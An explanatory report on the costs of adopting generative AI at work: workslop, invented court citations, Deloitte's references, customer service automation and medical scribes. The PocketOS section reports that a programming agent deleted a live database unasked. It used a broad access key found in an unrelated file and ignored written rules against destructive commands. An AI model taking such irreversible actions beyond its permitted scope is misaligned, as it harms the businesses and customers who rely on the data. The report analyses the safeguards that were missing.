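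DORA also cites a survey by its parent, Google Cloud, in which 78% of executives reported a return from at least one use of generative AI. This standard is lenient because a single success is enough to meet it. If a firm tries ten uses and each has an independent 14% chance of producing a return, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.86^10, or about 78%. Google's figure is compatible with most uses of AI failing, and it doesn't show whether the returns from the successes covered the cost of the failures.

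### Delayed gains or failure?

Disappointing early results may come before larger gains. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a pattern they called the productivity J-curve. Before firms can benefit from a technology like AI, they have to train people, organise data and redesign work. Statistics count the hours this takes but mostly leave out what the hours produce, because no customer buys it. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms make these investments, and too high later, when they benefit from them.

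A firm that sells 100 units per 100 hours of work might spend 10 of those hours reorganising and sell only 92 units. Its measured productivity falls by 8%, but if the reorganisation is worth 10 units to the firm, its actual output is 102. When it later sells 108 units in 100 hours, its measured productivity rises by 17% from the low point, partly because of the earlier reorganisation. Brynjolfsson and co-authors estimated that US productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure when such hidden investment in computers is counted.

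DORA uses the same name for something slightly different. It expects performance itself to dip while developers learn the tools, check the code and adapt their testing, and it advises managers to budget for the dip as a tuition cost. That is sensible advice for a firm that is learning. But DORA also says that nobody can predict how deep or long the dip will be, so almost any bad result would fit, including that of a failed project, which also begins with costs and no gains.

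A firm can start to tell delayed gains from failure by looking at what it has built. Baslandze and colleagues found that subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones. Training can produce lasting skills, but a subscription that nobody has learned to use well produces nothing that could raise productivity later. A firm on a J-curve should be able to show redesigned work, trained staff, and falling checking times and error rates, even if its profits aren't improving.

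If the J-curve holds, firms that invest more in training, data and reorganisation should later gain more from AI. The European study found that investment in software, data and training strengthened the gains, although good management may explain both the investment and the gains. The gains should also grow with time since adoption. Researchers who check this have to include firms that gave up, because the survivors alone would show rising gains even if most projects had failed.

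Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, so they can compare the executives' forecasts with what happens by the end of 2028. If most firms still report no effect by then and have pushed the expected gains back another three years, the more likely explanation will be that AI has failed to raise productivity.

Rising productivity among early adopters would not show that adopting early helped, because the models are improving as well. A firm that adopted AI in 2023 may do better in 2027 just because it has a better model, which a newcomer can buy on the same day. Researchers would need to compare similar firms that use the same model at the same time but started using AI in different years. If the late adopters catch up within a few months, the early ones gained little from their extra years of learning.

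## What does it cost the professionals who use and check the output?

An LLM can write a 20-page report in minutes, but a careful reader may need most of a day to check it. When a firm uses AI to produce more documents, the extra checking falls on the people who read and sign them. Estimates of the time saved can easily leave out this work. If an error gets through, the person who signed the document is usually held responsible.

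### Cheap drafts and expensive checks

Suppose three junior accountants each write one memo a day, and their manager takes an hour to check each one. With an AI tool, each accountant writes four a day. The manager used to spend three hours a day checking and now needs 12. Software teams have the same bottleneck in code review, but automated tests catch some errors in code, and there is no such test for a memo on tax law.

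Readers used to treat a memo's polish as some evidence that the author had thought about the substance, because writing well and giving full references took effort. An LLM can make a careless memo look as polished as a careful one, so readers have to check both.

### Workslop

If the sender doesn't check AI-generated work, the recipient may get workslop and have to redo it. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, report a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees:

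| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Could recall receiving workslop that affected their work | 41% |
| Said at least some AI-generated work they sent colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality | 53% |
| Said this of at least half the AI-generated work they sent | 10% |
| Said leaders encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions | 41% |

Recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes on each instance of AI-generated "workslop", according to eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With 'Workslop'*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* that just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level. Of the respondents, 18% had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers. About half thought colleagues who sent it were less creative, capable and reliable.

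The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, based on the time lost and on respondents' salaries. For an organisation with 10,000 staff, that gives

10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 ≈ $9.15 million a year.

This is $915 per employee, or about 23 hours a year (half an hour a week) at an assumed wage of $40 an hour. An AI tool that saved the average employee more time than that would still be worth having, before counting its price and other costs.

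The estimate also relies on people's memory of particular incidents, and they probably remember the worst ones best. Another survey answer suggests that two hours is too high for a typical case. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. At that rate, someone who receives 50 documents a month would get about eight pieces of workslop and lose about 15 hours to them at two hours each. At $40 an hour, that would cost about $600, more than three times the survey's figure. Either most workslop takes much less than two hours to deal with, or respondents overestimated how common it is.

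The calculation does not compare AI-generated work with the bad work that people produce by hand. If half of the affected employees would have received equally poor work anyway, AI would be responsible for only about $4.6 million. The calculation also leaves out the sender's time. If the sender saves one hour and the recipient loses two, the firm's net loss is one hour.

Two of the three authors work for BetterUp, Robichaux as chief executive and Niederhoffer as chief scientist. The third, Hancock, is a professor at Stanford. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes BetterUp as a leadership coaching platform. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* presents the figures alongside an advertisement for the company's services. BetterUp therefore benefits if employers believe that workslop is expensive and that better leadership can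 prevent it.

Niederhoffer and colleagues blame management for giving vague instructions to use AI and for excessive workloads. One company president told them that the board's only guidance was to "use it everywhere every day". Employees who felt competent and in control of AI tools were half as likely to create workslop, and those who trusted their team created 61% less. These are correlations from a single survey. Overwork may lead employees both to distrust their team and to send careless work, in which case more trust alone would not help. Still, blaming management is plausible and fits what happened at MedTech, where a usage target led to thousands of pointless queries.

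### How invented cases reach courts

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. An LLM asked for a supporting decision can invent one, with a believable case name, court and page number. If the lawyer doesn't look it up, the invented case goes into the filing.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six non-existent decisions, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client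 and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He punished them partly for defending the fake decisions, which he considered bad faith.

A lawyer can cite a fake case without opening a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court in London. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer in a web search, according to an extract posted by guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* Specialist research tools also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found rates of 17–33% in legal tools that look up real documents, though it tested older versions.

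Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and label the details. With a few exceptions, he includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the count omits fakes that nobody noticed. The United States is prominent partly because its court records are easy to get. The count can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without any problem. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered".

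Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 14 US entries involving lawyers from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October.

### What a lawyer risks by not checking

The usual financial penalty is modest. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill AI found 158 with a sum of more than $1, and the median of those sums was $3,000. If checking every citation in a brief takes a lawyer five hours, worth $1,000, and a $3,000 penalty is the only risk, checking makes financial sense only when skipping it carries more than a one-in-three chance of the penalty. A lawyer who skips the check also risks losing clients or the right to practise. In June 2026 a US appeals court fined lawyers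 $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Even so, a lawyer with a deadline may take the risk, because checking is certain to use up the five hours.

The other side's lawyers also have to check the citations, and they bear the cost unless they can recover it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. In Canada, Ontario's regulator of lawyers won $31,150 in costs against another lawyer, Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports.

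The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI tools, but it may shrink as he finds older decisions. His list grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November but had only 117 from the fourth quarter so far, so some of the additions were probably older.

Fewer invented cases also doesn't mean proportionally less checking, because the remaining errors are harder to find. Hicks sets out which check catches which mistake:

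| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free online search for the citation |
| The case exists but does not support the argument | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator, a database that tracks whether decisions still stand |
| The brief gives up a point or drops a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

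Software can do the first check in seconds. The second can take an hour per case, and the last requires a lawyer skilled enough to write the brief. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points they didn't need to or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

Looking up only the citation can also give false reassurance. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying the citations. The corrected version removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

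### Deloitte's references

No court reviews consultants' reports, so their errors may go unnoticed unless an interested reader finds them. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers on benefits who don't meet their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

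According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problems and alerted the press. In correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, a journalist listed some of the errors, including citations on six pages to books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had never written, although she had published blog posts with similar titles.

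Deloitte apologised and told the department that it had transcribed some references poorly. It then told the Department of Finance that generative AI had probably contributed to the errors. The client department had approved AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, complained that nobody had told her department that AI was the cause. At her request, Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's original value.

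Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and says the findings and recommendations are unaffected. It bases this claim on a review that its own chief risk officer directed. The claim is plausible, since the AI tasks Deloitte disclosed were mostly editorial. But the department had paid for independent assurance and now had to rely on Deloitte's word that the rest of the report was sound. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

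The case also shows how a firm can misjudge which uses of AI need checking. A completed reference implies that the publication exists, but formatting references looks like clerical work, so it may have seemed to need less supervision than analysing code. Someone could have checked whether a cited publication existed in a library catalogue within minutes. Instead, Rudge, senior officials, Deloitte's risk staff and a journalist all spent time on the problem.

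### Does AI make work more intense?

Even when the output is good, AI can make a job more tiring. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work on site two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, and conducted more than 40 interviews. ITPro reports that the company offered all staff AI subscriptions but did not require them to use the tools.

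Ye told Counts that work intensified in three ways. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent requests to AI tools at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they had fewer breaks. They also kept several tasks going at once, for example by running AI agents in the background during meetings. Ye fears that managers come to expect this extra effort, which pushes people to do still more.

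Longer working hours could make AI look more productive than it is. Suppose an employee who produced 100 units in 40 hours now produces 110 in 44. Output per employee has risen by 10%, but output per hour hasn't changed. A firm that measures sales per employee would record a gain that came entirely from longer hours.

The study can't show how much of the change AI caused. It covers one company and has no comparison group without AI, and technology companies can get busier for many other reasons. Its strength is that Ye watched people work instead of relying only on what they remembered. The software developer Willison (2026) recognised the pattern from his own work and called the productivity boost exhausting.

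Ye's interviewees also described momentum and a sense that they could do more, although some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work overall. Other professionals value the help. Some of the programmers METR approached would not work without AI even for pay. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* that 62% of Microsoft product managers who manage no staff used generative AI daily or almost daily in spring 2025. Microsoft sells these tools and encourages staff to use them, and frequent use doesn't prove that they lighten the work. But if AI takes over dull work and the employer doesn't fill the time it frees, the job may well improve.

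### Learning less from the work

People who rely on AI may also fail to learn enough to check its output. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. All had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. A random half also had an AI assistant, based on the older OpenAI model GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

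Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it. The study also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is statistically significant either way. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, which people need to do when they check AI-written code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, against one), and having to solve them probably taught them more.

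They gave up little speed in return. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though four people without AI did not finish the second task. Screen recordings showed that results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
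| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI and finished slightly faster. But the groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

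Other trials also suggest that AI's effect on people's skills depends on how they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

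Shen and Tamkin measured a failure to learn something new in about an hour, not the loss of an old skill by an experienced professional. They tested a chat assistant, and they expect AI agents to reduce learning further because agents need even less human participation. A programmer who never has to use Trio again loses nothing by not learning it. Failing to learn matters more to a firm that expects today's juniors to review AI-written code in five years, because they may finish their tasks on time without learning how to find the faults.

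### Can people get better at checking?

The evidence that training improves checking is mostly indirect. Niederhoffer and colleagues found less workslop among people who felt competent with AI, but those people may have produced better work before they had AI. Training in how to use a tool may also not help people judge its answers. In the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting were less likely to be right than those without AI. Lijo's AI reviewers caught every wrong figure when they knew the true error rate, so it may help to teach staff how often a tool fails at their particular task. An employer could test this by training a random half of its reviewers, planting errors in drafts and counting how many each half misses.

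Clear responsibility may help at an earlier stage, when people decide what to give to AI. Ulloa and colleagues found that product managers considered their own responsibility for a task's outcome when making that decision. This doesn't show that they checked the results more thoroughly, and a reviewer who is responsible still needs time to read. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief containing invented authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local lawyer took responsibility but said he had received the filing at the last minute. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

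## What does it cost customers, patients and the public?

Bank customers and patients have less control over AI errors than a lawyer, who can decline to sign a brief that nobody has checked. Someone else chose the AI tool for them, and they may not know when it has failed. An AI customer service assistant may leave a problem unsolved, and an AI agent with access to live systems may delete records that other businesses depend on. AI tools that write medical notes can introduce errors that nobody notices until another doctor relies on the note.

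### Klarna brings people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. OpenAI reports that in its first month the assistant cut the time customers needed to resolve a request from 11 minutes to less than 2, and repeat enquiries by 25%. Klarna later changed its view of how much service it should automate:

| Date | What Klarna said |
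|---|---|
| Early 2024 | The assistant handles two thirds of chats, does the work of 700 full-time agents and satisfies customers as well as people do |
| May 2025 | It still handles two thirds of enquiries, but customers should always be able to reach a person |
| November 2025 | It does the work of 853 agents, has saved $60 million and still matches people on satisfaction |
| February 2026 | The company focused too much on cost, and is recruiting its own customers as part-time agents |

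Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had given cost too much weight when organising its customer service and that the result was "lower quality", according to CX Dive's *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*. An analyst at the research firm Forrester said customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions.

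It is unclear how many people lost work. CX Dive reports that Klarna laid off workers, but *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Siemiatkowski's claim that the company used fewer outside contractors and didn't replace people who left, so nobody at Klarna lost a job. A contractor's employee could have lost a job without appearing in Klarna's count.

Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but the number of active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The assistant may therefore still have saved money, as claimed.

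The assistant gets easier questions than human agents do, so equal satisfaction scores are weaker evidence that it does the job as well as they do. Suppose human agents handle equal numbers of simple and difficult problems, and satisfy 90% of customers with simple ones and 70% with difficult ones. Their average is 80%. An assistant that handles only simple problems and satisfies 80% of customers would match that average, but do 10 percentage points worse than people on the same problems. A fall in repeat enquiries is also ambiguous, because customers stop asking both when their problem is solved and when they give up.

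Customers as a group may still gain. If nine in ten save nine minutes each, as Klarna's first figures suggest, customers save time overall unless the tenth loses more than 81 minutes. An average doesn't show the loss to that tenth customer, who may have an unusual problem and no other way to get help. A wrong answer can also cost money, as when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund.

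Klarna's newest satisfaction scores are for human agents. Siemiatkowski said in February 2026 that scores for the customers it had recruited as agents were "through the roof", but Mitchell gives no numbers. In 2025 Qualtrics, which sells survey software, asked more than 20,000 consumers about their use of AI. Nearly one in five of those who had used it for customer service said they got no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI use in general.

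Results are better when AI assists human agents instead of replacing them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company as it introduced a tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour, and their customers asked for a manager less often. The agents could ignore bad suggestions, so fewer of the tool's errors reached customers.

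### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice assistant. The bank said the assistant had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. It accepted that the jobs were not redundant and that it had not properly considered everything relevant to the decision.

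Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week hardly supported cutting 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls a week for each job, or nine per working day. At 38 hours a week per employee, the reduction would free 45 people only if the average call took about 51 minutes. The assistant might also have shortened other calls, but the bank could have measured that before announcing redundancies.

In this case a union had the information and legal standing to challenge the bank, but customers who waited longer on the phone had neither. They would have struggled to tell whether the assistant, a staff shortage or a busy week had caused the delay.

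### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted its live database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account, written before the company got its data back. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. Together they describe the following sequence on Friday 24 April:

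1. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the system.
2. It came across a login credential that did not match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do so it needed an access key, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key gave access to everything in its Railway account.
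4. The agent sent a single deletion command. Railway's system accepted the key and deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The backups attached to the volume disappeared too, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

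Abdelwahab explains that Railway had another copy of the data because it keeps disaster backups at a separate site, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. Crane says he alerted Railway within 10 minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether recovery was possible. A faster response could have spared the rental firms most of the disruption. They had chosen PocketOS as their supplier but had no say in its use of Cursor or Railway.

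### The model's error and the missing safeguards

The model made a serious mistake by deleting something it had not checked, but several other things had to go wrong before that mistake could reach the rental firms:

| Stage | What went wrong | What would have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model chose an irreversible action without checking what it would affect | Asking a person first |
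| Instructions | Written rules against destructive commands did not stop the agent | A block that the agent could not bypass |
| Access key | The agent could read a key with access to the whole account | A narrower key, stored out of the agent's reach |
| Deletion | Railway's older programming interface deleted data at once | The 48-hour undo period that Railway's dashboard already had |
| Backups | Crane had no recent copy that he could restore himself | A regular copy with a different provider |

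Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could create keys with limited access. Crane says every Railway key had full access, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the process for creating a key didn't make the choice clear. Either way, a customer could easily create a key with far more access than the job required. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

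Crane later asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the command would affect only the test version, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is poor evidence of the cause, because an LLM can produce a plausible explanation from a conversation record even if it doesn't match what led to the action. The record of commands and permissions is more reliable, and it shows safeguards that would have worked whatever the agent's reason.

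People make the same kind of mistake. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted data from the live database while trying to clear a secondary copy. Several of the company's backup methods failed, and it permanently lost about six hours of customers' data. Neither case shows whether agents or engineers make such errors more often per task. But an agent can try many more actions in a day, so giving it the same access could lead to more accidents even if each action is as safe as an engineer's.

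An undo period doesn't protect against every kind of data loss. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally deleted data inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that this case was very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway keeps its own safeguards for volumes.

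Crane still uses AI every day and told Leib that it would be stupid not to. He also said, "I thought we were protected." That belief made the adoption riskier than it looked. He could have tested it beforehand by using the same key to try to delete a dummy volume and then restore it.

### AI tools that write medical notes

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses an LLM to write a medical note. The doctor is supposed to read, correct and sign the note. Even a patient who agrees to the recording has no control over how carefully the doctor checks it.

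Two randomised trials from 2025 tested whether AI scribes help doctors. Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin gave 66 clinicians a scribe at staggered times over 24 weeks.

| Trial | Time spent on notes | Burnout |
|---|---|---|
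| UCLA, Nabla's scribe | 9.5% less than without a scribe | Small improvement |
| UCLA, Microsoft's scribe | 1.7% less (not significant) | Small improvement |
| Wisconsin, Abridge's scribe | About 30 minutes less per day | 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale |

The UCLA doctors normally spent about four and a half minutes on a note, so a 9.5% saving is roughly 25 seconds per note, or eight minutes over a day with 20 patients. But they used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, Nabla's scribe cut the time doctors spent on each note it wrote by nearly a third. A clinic that counts on such savings should find out how often its doctors will use the tool.

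Burnout is harder to measure, because doctors report it themselves and know whether they have a scribe. Studies without a control group tend to report larger improvements. In one such study of 263 clinicians (Olson and colleagues, 2025), the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but some might have felt better without a scribe. The randomised results still make a real benefit likely. Patients may also benefit if a less exhausted doctor listens better, although neither trial was designed to detect a change in patients' health.

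### Errors in AI notes and in human notes

Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence against transcripts of the consultations. They found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' sentences, or roughly four invented sentences for every ten notes, at about 29 sentences per note. The doctors judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts that should have been reflected in them. Some of the notes came from experimental versions of the software, so a finished product may do better.

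Omissions in an AI-drafted note are harder for a doctor to notice than false statements. The doctor can read and question a false statement that a patient takes a blood thinner, but has to remember the conversation to notice a missing allergy, which is difficult at the end of a day with 20 patients.

Notes written by people contain many errors too. Before AI scribes were common, Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 22,000 US patients who had read their own notes. About 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Asgari and colleagues, because patients and doctors judge notes by different standards, and the standard strongly affects the error rate.

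Palm and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by having the same reviewers assess AI notes and medical experts' notes on the same 97 recorded consultations. The reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the experts' notes, but they preferred the AI note somewhat more often (47% against 39%) and rated the AI notes as more thorough. The experts worked from recordings, so doctors writing from memory between appointments might include invented content in more than 20% of their notes.

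On these figures, doctors would have to correct just over a third of the faulty AI notes to match the human rate. That seems achievable, since people correct transcription errors well. Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that dictation software got 7.4% of words wrong, but only 0.3% were still wrong in the signed notes. Dictation errors are often obvious nonsense, though, whereas an LLM's inventions usually read like the rest of the note. To learn how many errors remain after doctors' corrections, a hospital would need to keep the recordings long enough to compare them with the signed notes.

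### What incident counts can show

Like Charlotin's list of invented court cases, public lists of AI incidents contain only known failures and no count of total use. The number of reports is roughly

number of uses × failure rate × share of failures reported.

If use of AI tools grows fivefold, the failure rate halves and the share of failures that people report doubles, the number of reports also grows fivefold. The rise in reports would make AI seem to be getting more dangerous, even though each use had become half as likely to fail. The public would still face two and a half times as many failures, so a lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean less total harm.

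Firms have good reasons not to report failures. A report can drive customers away, help someone sue, or show attackers where a system is weak. Crane went public while he was trying to get his data back, and his post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A company that quietly restored a backup after the same mistake would probably not appear in any count of failures. Many customer service failures are too small to report, even if thousands of people lose half an hour each.

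Some reports are also wrong. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, repeated the story with an early denial from the broadcaster, TV4, and noted that blaming AI had become fashionable. Tom's Hardware blamed an agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, but its article reported that TV4 had investigated and attributed the loss to human error.

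Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation found no AI was involved. A backup had also failed, so the producers had to re-edit the series from the raw footage, and TV4 postponed it to 2027. Although TV4 was investigating its own programme, its finding is better evidence than the unnamed sources' claims. The case should be counted as a backup failure rather than an AI failure.

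Even well-documented cases gain errors as they are retold. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, carries a press article that dates the PocketOS deletion to Friday 25 April 2026, although that date was a Saturday. The database's own entry, on its *Railway API* page, gives the correct date.

Incident reports can show how a system fails. Railway learned from just one confirmed case that its older interface needed an undo period. To find out how often customers go without help, a bank could choose 1,000 finished conversations at random and ask the customers a week later whether their problem was solved. If all of them replied and 50 said no, the rate would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The bank could then ask the same question of customers who had spoken to a person about similar problems.

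## When is it better to adopt early, and when to wait?

A bank can find out how often its AI assistant fails customers only after some customers have used it, and the failures that provide this evidence also harm those customers. A firm therefore has to decide both when to start using AI and how extensively to use it, though people arguing about early adoption often treat these as one decision. Most euro area firms have already started, and nearly half of those that weren't using AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026, according to a June 2026 blog post by the ECB. Very few use it intensively, so they still have to decide how extensively to use it.

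### The case for adopting early

One argument for early adoption is that people learn to use AI by using it. This is supported by the experience of MedTech, where most staff had not tried the assistant until the company required them to. But some of what people learn applies only to one version of a tool, and the programmers who had an assistant write all their code learned little. Knowledge of the firm's own tasks, such as which errors matter and how to catch them, lasts longer. A small group of staff can gain this knowledge without a full rollout.

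A second argument for adopting early is that reorganising a firm takes years, so firms should start now. There is good evidence that it is slow. Schubert found that firms pushed into remote work during the pandemic later took up generative AI more readily, and the J-curve describes the same kind of slow investment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption in safety-critical work trails invention by decades. However, a firm can do much of the slow work before using AI on customers' cases. It can tidy its records, write down how staff make decisions, collect past cases with known answers and restrict its access keys. The argument therefore supports preparing early more than it supports rolling out AI early.

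Advocates also warn that rivals will gain an advantage. Few seem to have done so by early 2026, since most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on productivity or employment. But even one competitor that does benefit could be dangerous, and the German firms that cut prices on learning of rivals' adoption in Menkhoff's experiment evidently expected tougher competition. Buying the same model later won't bring back customers who have already left. A column in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) cites the American retailer Sears as a company that acted too late, but choosing an example with hindsight leaves out the firms that waited and lost nothing.

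The last argument for adopting early is that staff will use the tools anyway. The Melbourne survey supports this, so if a firm waits, its staff may use the tools unsupervised. But the argument applies mainly to chat assistants, which anyone can open in a browser. Most employees can't connect an AI agent to the payroll system without the employer's help, so the firm can still wait before allowing that.

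### The case for waiting

AI tools improve and their prices change within months. Whether that justifies waiting depends on how much of the early work a firm can reuse. Suppose connecting a tool to a firm's systems costs 15 and the tool then brings in 10 a year. A year later, a tool that brings in 20 a year comes out. Over five years the firm's choices are:

| Plan | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
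| Wait a year for the better tool | 4 × 20 − 15 | 65 |
| Start now, then switch and redo all the work | 10 − 15 + 4 × 20 − 15 | 60 |
| Start now, then switch and reuse most of the work | 10 − 15 + 4 × 20 − 3 | 72 |

Starting now is better if the cost of switching later is less than the 10 that the firm gains in the first year. A firm that can easily replace the model behind its software therefore has less reason to wait.

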